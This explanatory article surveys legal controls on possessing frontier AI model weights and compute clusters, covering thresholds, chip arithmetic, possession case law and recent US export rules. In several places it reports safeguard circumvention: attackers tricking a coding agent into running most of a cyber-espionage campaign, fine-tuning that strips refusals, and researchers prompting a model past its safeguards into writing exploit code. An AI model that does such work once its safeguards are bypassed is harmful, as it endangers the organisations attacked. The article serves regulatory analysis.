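# Controls on Possession of and Access to Frontier AI Model Weights and Large Compute Clusters

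## Model weights, compute clusters and why the law looks at who holds them

Controls on frontier AI are legal rules about who may make, supply, hold or use the most capable artificial intelligence models and the large groups of chips, called compute clusters, that train and run them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. The United States has tried several such controls since 2023, mostly through export law. The rules apply both to a model's weights, which are stored in a computer file, and to compute clusters. Much of the difficulty in drafting them comes from the difference between the two. A thief can copy the file overnight without removing the original, whereas a cluster fills a building and needs its own supply of power.

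### Weights, training and running

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". A single weight means nothing by itself, but a model uses billions of them, in the right order, to turn a question into an answer. Anyone with the file of weights, widely available software and enough hardware can run the model without the training data or an account with the developer.

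Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At two bytes per weight, that makes a file of 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large consumer hard drive. Running the model takes more hardware, because the chips must hold the weights in their own memory. The common version of the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full file needs 70 of them, or 18 if each weight is first compressed to half a byte. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs two H100s.

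K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The leading models of the American developer Anthropic are closed-weight. The company sells access that lets customers send text to a model and receive answers, but it keeps the weights to itself.

Training sets the model's weights. The developer's computers feed in a stretch of text, compare the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations (single steps of arithmetic) per weight for each fragment, and inference takes two. By that rule, training a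 model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while producing an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, tens of billions of times fewer. A great many organisations can therefore run a frontier model that very few could have trained.

Someone who holds the weights can also train the model a little further, at a small fraction of the original cost, to remove the refusals that the developer put in. Executive Order 14110 allowed for something like this. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the class of powerful general models it covered, applied even if the developer supplied technical safeguards against the dangerous uses.

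### Counting operations and chips

The abbreviation FLOP causes confusion because writers use it for both the total number of operations in a training run and the number of operations a chip or cluster can perform per second. Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ total operations for models and a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical full speed, would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

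US export law uses its own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 manages roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit ones, and both products come to about 16,000. Where a chip's products differ, the highest one counts, and the faster speeds that vendors quote for matrices full of zeros are excluded. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, which also gives 16,000 per chip. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that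 runs US export controls, moved chips below 21,000 TPP from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for buyers in China, provided that their memory bandwidth also stayed under a limit.

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it is a convenient unit for measuring compute. A thousand H100s amount to 16 million TPP, or about 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years, while the same run on sixteen H100s would take two centuries. Both would take longer in practice, since no real run keeps every chip at its theoretical maximum.

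A compute cluster is a set of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one task. The network matters as much as the number of chips, because a thousand chips in a thousand offices are no use for training a large model. Executive Order 14110 therefore counted only machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second. Its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. BIS has since loosened the single-site requirement. Its November 2026 rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

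### Making, supplying, holding and using

A law can regulate a model or a cluster at four points: making, supplying, holding and using. Making means training the model, or manufacturing the chips and assembling them into a cluster. Supplying means selling chips or publishing a weights file. It also includes renting out computing time or selling access to a hosted model, even though the chips and weights stay where they are. Holding means controlling the disk that stores the weights or operating the data center that houses the chips, whether or not anyone uses them. Using means running the model, or running a job on the chips, for any purpose.

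Lawmakers often regulate several of these at once. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report both their training activities (making) and "the ownership and possession of the model weights" (holding). It also required anyone who came to "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster to report it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November 2026 rule puts obligations both on the companies that supply advanced chips and on those that possess them after export.

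The four activities should be kept distinct because different people may be doing them. When a company in one country rents chips in another, the data centre holds the chips and the tenant uses them. For years that arrangement was hard to fit into export law, which governs things that cross borders. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that merely providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

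A legislator might single out possession of model weights because nobody can recall a copy. A company that hosts its own model can turn it off. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company disabled them for every customer in the world at short notice. But a developer cannot turn off a copy on somebody else's disk. The developer can stop publishing the file, and a court can order one holder to delete it, but neither can show that the last copy is gone. Rules on making models do nothing about a model that already exists, and rules on supply can do little more once the file is out. Holders use the weights privately on their own machines, and investigators may discover that use only through the damage it causes. Possession begins before any harm and continues, so investigators have a chance to find it before the harm occurs.

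The reasons are nearly the opposite for large clusters, which are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes advanced models as the product of data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, so expensive to build that many developers rent instead. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. That figure leaves open how many separate owners there are, but it suggests a field small enough for a regulator to map. Outsiders can already map part of it. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Malaysia's trade minister has since said that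 data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Satellite pictures can show a data center but not who uses it or for what. Patel, for example, worried that much of Malaysia's new capacity served Chinese companies, which the pictures would not reveal. The operator knows more. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider has at least its billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate how much computing it used, though not to establish what data went into it. The holder of a cluster may therefore be able to report what others do with it, which is not true of someone who holds a file of model weights.

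Controls on possession don't reach attackers who can use a model without holding its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group that the company linked to the Chinese state targeted roughly thirty organisations. The group deceived Anthropic's coding agent into treating the job as defensive security testing, and the agent carried out an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work. The attackers never had the weights, so a ban on possession would not have covered them, and the company hosting the model caught them instead. The argument for controlling possession is strongest where no host can detect misuse.

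### The central difficulty, and four holders

A weights file or a compute cluster doesn't show what its holder intends to do with it. A hospital's copy of a model is identical to an extortionist's. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed it once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's capability is limited, but every copy has it, including those used to summarise discharge letters. Similarly, the same chips can train a model to read medical scans or to write malicious code. Nearly everyone who downloads such weights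 or buys a rack of such chips probably has legitimate purposes, as the hospital does. A rule that targets attackers by restricting what people may hold will therefore affect many legitimate users before it affects an attacker.

Four invented holders make the problem concrete, and any draft control can be tried on them:

- A hospital group has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on 16 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip to which the H100 belongs).
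- A university has 1,000 H100 chips, about 16 million TPP.
- A Malaysian data centre rents computing capacity to 40 customers, one of which has a Chinese parent company.
- A private individual holds a leaked copy of a closed frontier model.

Only the person with the leaked copy looks like a suspect from these facts, and we aren't told how the copy arrived or whether its holder knows what it is. For the other three, how much they hold is a poor guide to whether they are a concern. The university has more than sixty times as many chips as the hospital but no evident connection with anything unlawful. Whether the data centre is a concern depends on one tenant out of forty.

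### The rules so far, and a change of vocabulary

American policy has changed quickly and reversed course more than once. Executive Order 14110 created its reporting duties in October 2023, but they lapsed when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (GovTech, *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader*). That same month BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also introduced controls on advanced closed-weight models (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, 2025). In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. In November 2026 BIS extended its chip controls to cover remote use of data centres by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, where the data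 centres are located elsewhere.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the remote-access rule took effect and formally rescinded it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the rescinded parts. Drafters can still use the rule's worked-out text as a precedent, but there is no record of how it performed.

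Recent American documents may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to make this change. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order changes only the name, at least for now. It defines SI as whatever the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers, and it does not require agencies to alter regulations they have already issued. BIS adopted the term within weeks, in the release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), so a search of American law on the subject now has to use both terms. The order also gave the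 President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which may be wider, so a control that uses the federal term should state which definition applies.

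## Deciding which weights and clusters are covered

Lawmakers have tried four tests for deciding which model weights to cover: how much computation went into training, what the model can do, how it compares with the best model anyone may download, and whether it is on an official list. For clusters, they mostly use computing speed, and the thresholds they have enacted or proposed range from 16 H100s to about 100,000.

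The right threshold depends on the control's purpose. If the purpose is to keep a given level of dangerous capability from people who might misuse it, the threshold has to fall over time, because developers can reach that level with less training each year. The threshold has to rise with the frontier if the control is meant to protect a lead over rivals. A drafter who borrows a threshold from a law with the other purpose will have to revise it in the opposite direction from the one that law requires.

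### Training operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance, since a model of a given design generally improves with more of it. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they know in advance whether such a rule will apply. BIS chose 10²⁶ because copies of weaker models were already held around the world and foreign developers offered their own, so a lower threshold would have been ineffective.

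The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models exceeded this threshold at the end of 2024 and that none was known to exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶. Some important models fall between the two. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. If that estimate is right, a 10²⁶ rule would not have covered OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025.

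A single threshold also works poorly for some kinds of model. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

Training compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms make training about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in January 2027, so a rule with a 10²⁶ threshold would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

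Developers can also shift computation from training to use. A model that uses more computation on each answer, for instance by trying many solutions and keeping the best, can match one that had more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer usually cuts the training computation needed by a factor of about 100, within limits, and recommend that thresholds account for this. This complicates a control on possession, because the computation available for answers depends on the holder's hardware, and the same file can do more on the university's 1,000 chips than on the hospital's 16.

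A holder also cannot determine the number of training operations from the file. The file shows how many weights the model has but not how much text it was trained on, which developers of closed models often keep secret. The training-operations test therefore works well for a developer, who has the records, but poorly for anyone who obtains the weights later.

### Capability tests, comparisons and lists

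Testing for dangerous capabilities is more direct than measuring computation. When Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, he asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of the cost and quantity of computation. The EU AI Act allows for this, since the European Commission can classify a model based on benchmarks or by its own decision.

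Test results are a difficult basis for deciding which models are covered because they depend on the tester. A model may fail because the tester gave it poor tools or because its safeguards made it refuse, and a later holder can supply better tools or remove the safeguards. Results also come only after the developer has trained the model, by which time thieves may have taken it. A hospital can hardly be expected to find out whether its model can help design a pathogen, so in practice holders would have to rely on published tests run by others.

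An earlier draft of SB 1047 combined capability with compute by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. More efficient training would not have exempted a model, but developers would have had to argue about what counted as similar performance.

The diffusion rule exempted a closed model if its training had taken fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced open model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to make the comparison. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better open one was freely available. The exemption would have expanded automatically as open models improved. That suits a control meant to protect a lead better than one meant to limit danger, because the best open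 model may also be dangerous. An aggregate score can also hide a closed model's unusual strength in one field, such as biology.

The diffusion rule did not control published weights. A leaked file that anyone can download is published in the everyday sense, so a thief might remove a model from control by posting its weights online, unless the definition of "published" requires the developer's consent.

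A list of named models is the easiest test for a holder to understand. The Commerce Department took this approach in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which applied to two particular models. An agency can also publish a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each listed file, so that anyone can check a copy without knowing how the developer made the model. But a list doesn't cover a new model until someone adds it, and a hash identifies only exact copies, because changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different hash.

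### Altered copies and models trained from other models

All of these tests therefore need a rule for derived models. People commonly change weights in four ways:

- Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a small amount of specialised data.
- Compression stores each weight with fewer bits or removes some weights altogether.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.
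- Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher.

Compressing or merging models takes little or no training, so it adds almost nothing to a count of operations. If the law treats the result as a new model with its own count, that count starts near zero. The diffusion rule partly addressed this problem by including later training in the total, and its provisions on foreign-made models expressly kept fine-tuned and compressed versions under control. SB 1047 had a category of "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. These provisions do not settle whether the result of merging a covered model with an uncovered one is covered. The safest rule is to cover the merged model if either original model is covered.

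Fine-tuning is harder to regulate because so many people do it for good reasons. The diffusion rule let anyone add training to an open-weight model without bringing it under control, up to a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training needed to match the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. Suppose the most advanced published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, matching it would take as many, and a company fine-tunes it with another 2.2 × 10²⁵. The total passes 10²⁶, but the addition is under 25 per cent, so the company's version stays uncontrolled. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant improvement, of about two per cent, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original training. They recommend a stricter rule that counts fine-tuning when it exceeds 15 per cent, which would cover the company's version.

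The hospital is far below both limits. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion fragments of text takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, using the usual rule of six operations per weight per fragment. Sixteen H100s at full speed would finish in about seven hours. The same chips would take 40 years to use up the allowance of 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note that people who modify a model can raise its risks, even by accident, by making it more capable or weakening its safeguards. They expect rules on the original developers to be necessary, and would regulate those who modify models only where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The simplest approach for a possession rule is to keep altered copies of covered weights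 under control, however little computation the alteration took. An allowance like the diffusion rule's can then apply only to open models.

Distillation doesn't fit that approach, since the student has its own weights and contains no part of the teacher's file. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend assuming that distillation reduces the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, so a student trained on 2 × 10²⁵ operations could count as 2 × 10²⁶. They make a similar adjustment for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, and estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the computation. At the upper end, 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would be equivalent to 10²⁶. They acknowledge that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Distillation is also hard to prove, and because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models,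 a rule against training on a covered model's answers could catch developers who never set out to copy one. A drafter would need to limit the rule to deliberate, large-scale use.

### Converting the thresholds into chips

Clusters are easier to measure, provided that everyone does the arithmetic in the same way. Rahman gives the speed of 16 H100s as 15.84 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. One H100 therefore manages 990 trillion or 1,980 trillion. The TPP is the same either way:

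- 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP
- 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 TPP

The November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so 758 of them are enough to cross that threshold. The commonly quoted figure of 750 comes from rounding each chip's TPP up to 16,000. A drafter who mistakenly used the doubled speeds for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, would get 379 chips.

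Executive Order 14110 set its cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second without specifying a bit length. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits, so an operator of 70,000 H100s could have argued that its cluster was above or below it. Total processing performance (TPP) avoids this ambiguity because it takes bit length into account.

The lowest threshold comes from a draft treaty on superintelligence that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in 2025. According to Rahman, who works at the institute, the treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach at full speed.

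Newer chips reach the same thresholds in smaller numbers. Rahman lists Nvidia's GB200 system, which has 72 chips in a rack, at 162 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 2,250 trillion per chip, or 36,000 TPP. Reaching 12 million TPP then takes 334 chips, which fit in five racks.

| Threshold | Aggregate TPP | H100s | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, registration | 253,440 | 16 | 7 |
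| November 2026 rule, computing power supplied to a company from a listed country | 12,000,000 | 758 | 334 |
| Diffusion rule, yearly purchases exempt from licensing | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Diffusion rule, standard country allocation to the end of 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Executive Order 14110, at 8 bits | 800,000,000 | 50,500 | 22,000 |
| Executive Order 14110, at 16 bits | 1,600,000,000 | 101,000 | 44,000 |

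The larger figures are rounded, and the 8-bit row assumes that the GB200's speed doubles at 8 bits, as the H100's does.

A fixed threshold for computing capacity becomes stricter for hardware owners over time, while one based on training operations constrains developers less. Rahman estimates that chip speed per dollar improves by 37 per cent a year. If that continues, the cheapest cluster that crosses a given capacity threshold will cost about a fifth as much after five years, and many more organisations will be able to afford one.

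The November 2026 rule covers customers well before they have enough computing power to train the largest models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP amounts to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, five months for 10²⁵ and about two weeks for 10²⁴.

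### Networking, memory and power

Besides a threshold for computing speed, Executive Order 14110 set a Second condition for covered clusters, which was links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Rahman gives 300, in a passage that treats the order together with the BIS proposal for implementing it. Links at either speed are ordinary inside a data centre. But newer training methods let each site work alone for a while and then exchange a compressed summary of its results, over connections thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. A definition that requires fast links misses clusters that train this way.

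Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site below the draft treaty's registration threshold and trains for up to two years. In the simulation, $1.6 million worth of hardware would be enough to exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Exceeding the European threshold would take $31 million worth, and reaching 10²⁶ operations would take $3.8 billion worth.

The lowest of these figures is the most credible. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of 10²⁴ but only about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. The model would also be worse than its operation count suggests, since Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion version would be about as good as a conventional model trained on 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Slow-link training seriously weakens a low threshold, but using it to evade a high one so far looks expensive and unproven.

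His main fix is to add a second threshold, for memory. Memory limits the size of the model that each site can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. He would register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed was below the speed threshold. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an evasive run of 10²⁵ operations by about half, which would help deter evasion but not prevent it.

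Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, since an eight-chip H100 server has only 640 gigabytes of memory. The burden may grow, however, because by his figures a GB200 chip has 192 gigabytes, so seven of them would exceed the memory limit.

American controls on individual chips already cover memory. For exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits both TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The bandwidth limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must have an independent American laboratory test a sample of the chips, so the control does not depend on the seller's data sheet.

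A utility can measure a cluster's power draw without entering the building. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to conceal. The 758 chips at the November 2026 threshold need about half a megawatt, as much as many buildings use. Sixteen chips need 11 kilowatts, about the same as a home charger for an electric car. Power draw is therefore a good way to check for very large clusters but a poor way to define small ones, and a threshold based on it would need frequent revision as chips become more efficient.

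### Splitting and scheduled revision

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, most obviously by dividing a cluster or an order into parts. Export law already guards against this for individual chips. It controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. Without the second rule, a manufacturer could sell several small chips in place of one large one.

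The diffusion rule applied the same idea to purchases. It exempted small orders up to a total of 26.9 million TPP a year, counting everything one owner received from all exporters, and required the owner to certify the total. But the limit reset each January, so an owner could have accumulated about 5,000 H100s in three years. A stricter rule would count everything that the owner and companies under the same control already have.

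Under the November 2026 rule, whether sites count as linked depends on what they do together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres include those that balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. This test is better than one based on link speed because it can cover sites that train one model over slow connections. It is also harder for outsiders to apply, because the evidence is in the operators' records.

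Thresholds go out of date, so regulators usually revise them on a schedule. The diffusion rule raised one of its ceilings every quarter. An approved data-centre company could install 633 million TPP in most countries at the start of 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and eight times as much by 2027, after which BIS planned annual reviews. BIS meant to keep these clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. A published schedule lets companies plan, but it relies on a forecast of how fast the frontier will move. The EU AI Act instead lets the Commission amend its threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. This requires no forecast, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission acts.

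If a revision lowers a threshold, or a new chip makes it easier to reach, the rules can start to cover existing holders who have done nothing new. These holders need notice and time to comply.

### The four holders under these tests

The diffusion rule would not have controlled the hospital's weights, since the model is open-weight and the hospital's fine-tuning is tiny. Its 16 GPUs, if they are H100s, come to 253,440 TPP, about two per cent of the November 2026 threshold. The draft treaty covers only clusters above its limit, and the hospital's cluster is exactly at that limit. One more chip would put it over, as would Rahman's memory rule if the chips were Nvidia's GH200s, which have the same speed as the H100 but 144 gigabytes of memory each.

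The university's 1,000 H100s total 15.84 million TPP, nearly a third more than the threshold in the November 2026 rule. But the rule counts only computing power supplied to companies from the listed countries, so the remote-access control doesn't cover the university if it uses the chips for its own research outside those countries. The cluster's speed is about one per cent of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, but more than sixty times the draft treaty's limit.

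For the Malaysian data centre, total size matters less than the share that goes to one tenant. If it has 20,000 H100s and supplies 500 to the company with the Chinese parent, it is below the threshold, while a data centre with 1,000 chips that supplies 800 to the same company is above it. Renting through an intermediary makes no difference, according to National Law Review. Katten adds that a separate control already applies where such a company uses more than half of the capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips bound for Malaysia now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, except for certain recipients with American headquarters.

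Someone with a leaked copy of a model's weights may own no AI chips, in which case no cluster threshold applies. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training might cover the weights, but the holder probably couldn't tell. A published list of covered models would give much clearer notice, as long as it also covered altered copies. Since November 2026, American export law has had no numerical test for weights.

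## Defining possession and access

In criminal law, people generally possess something if they have custody or control of it and know about it. Custody means physically having the thing, and control means being able to decide what happens to it. Someone who leaves documents in a bank's safe-deposit box gives the bank custody but keeps control.

The closest case law on computer files concerns illegal images of children. Merely having such a file is a crime, so the English courts have had to decide what "having" one means. Their reasoning applies to model weights better than the policy behind it does. Almost nobody has a good reason to keep the images, but a hospital, for example, can have a good reason to keep a model. It is also harder to recognise a weights file, which looks like any other long list of numbers, than an image that anyone can open and see.

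### Deleted files and unnoticed copies

The defendant in *R v Porter* (2006) had deleted images from his computer, but they remained on the hard drive. According to Police Professional's *Indecent images deleted from computers, closure of premises and limits on power*, the trial judge told the jury that they need not consider whether he possessed the images, because he had the drive and retrieval was possible. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that a person who cannot retrieve a deleted image no longer has custody or control of it, just as if he had destroyed a printed photograph. Whether he could retrieve it was a question for the jury.

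Whether someone possesses a deleted file depends on their tools and skill. Law Gazette reports that experts in *R v Rowe* (2008) agreed the defendant would have needed specialist software to open his deleted files, and he did not appear to have any. The court found his convictions for those files unsafe. The jury had also heard nothing about how the deletions might bear on his knowledge. *R v Christopher Rowe (2008)*, a note from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, calls knowledge a necessary ingredient of criminal possession.

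Under this test, an engineer with recovery software may still possess model weights that she deleted yesterday, while a hospital manager who deleted the same weights but cannot recover them does not. That is fair in a criminal trial but awkward for a regulator who wants proof that the model is gone. A licence can separately require the holder to overwrite the file.

Control of model weights has to mean power over a particular copy. A holder who deletes the weights but keeps a backup with a cloud company still controls a copy. The ability to download a published model again can't count as control, because then everyone with an internet connection would possess it.

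Computers also make copies that their users did not intend. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the court held that copying an illegal image counts as "making" it only if the copying is intentional. Otherwise the same facts would amount to both possession and the more serious offence of making. Weights are routinely copied unintentionally. A programming tool may download a model the first time someone uses it, and a backup program copies whatever is in the folder. If a law prohibits copying weights but omits the word "intentionally", each of the hospital's overnight backups could be a new offence.

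A knowledge requirement protects people who don't know the file is there, but it should also require that holders know what the file is. Holders usually can't tell how much computation went into a model, so a definition that required this knowledge would cover almost nobody. Knowing which model they have should be enough. They need not know that the law covers it, just as a person who knowingly has a banned weapon need not know that it is banned.

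### Cloud hosts, encryption and divided files

A company that stores weights for a client has custody of the disks, but the client controls the file. Under the reasoning in *Porter*, having the disks is not enough to possess the weights. BIS took a similar approach to controlled data in 2011, when it advised that a cloud provider needed no export licence for foreign IT staff who could see such data on its network, because the provider was not the exporter (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). A possession rule can treat hosts similarly by covering them only if they can read the weights and know which model the weights belong to.

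American export law already has a usable test for encrypted files. Since 2016, storing unclassified technology or source code abroad has not counted as an export if the owner encrypts it end to end, to a specified standard, and does not intentionally keep it in certain listed countries. The export occurs when the owner gives a foreign person the "access information", which Latham & Watkins say can be a password, a decryption key or a file's location.

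A possession rule could similarly depend on access to the decryption key. An encrypted file is unusable to someone who has no way to get the key. Someone who has the key and can reach the file controls the weights, even if the file is on another company's disk. If one person has the file and an accomplice has the key, they possess the weights together.

Large models normally run split across many chips, which does not complicate the definition of possession when one organisation controls all the parts. But suppose ten people each keep 14 gigabytes of a 140-gigabyte model and connect their machines to run it. A definition that requires a complete copy would exclude all ten, while one that covers any fragment would include a person whose piece is useless. The definition should instead depend on whether the person can use the other parts, alone or by arrangement with others. It should also cover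 an incomplete file that the holder could repair, since otherwise someone could avoid the controls by deleting one layer of a model.

### Who holds a cluster

A weights file may have one holder, but several companies usually have some power over a large cluster.

| Party | Power over the cluster | Possession? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the machines, admits users and can disconnect them | Yes |
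| Owner | Can sell the chips or end the operator's contract | If nobody else operates the cluster |
| Tenant | Chooses what to run on the share it rents | No, it has access |
| Reseller | Chooses its own customers and can disconnect them | Usually not, it has access and supplies it |
| Lender | Can seize the chips if the borrower defaults | Only after taking over |

The table assigns possession to whoever can decide who uses the cluster and can disconnect any user. A tenant may rent whole servers for a year and run whatever it likes, but the operator can still switch the servers off. Duties need not fall only on the operator, since the reseller may be the only company that knows the final customer, and the owner can tell a regulator who the operator is. BIS uses wider wording. According to WilmerHale, the BIS rule of November 2026 applies to anyone "in possession of, or responsible for" the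 hardware, including an operator that did not import it.

Access limits attached to individual machines may not work in a cloud. An older export licence exception let companies export certain computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) conceded that the condition could not apply to a cloud that spread jobs over many machines if no one could tell which machine a user had reached. An access limit for a cluster therefore has to apply to the operator's service as a whole.

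### The June 2026 directive

The most important attempt so far to control access without possession involved two models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

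On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either of two Anthropic models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

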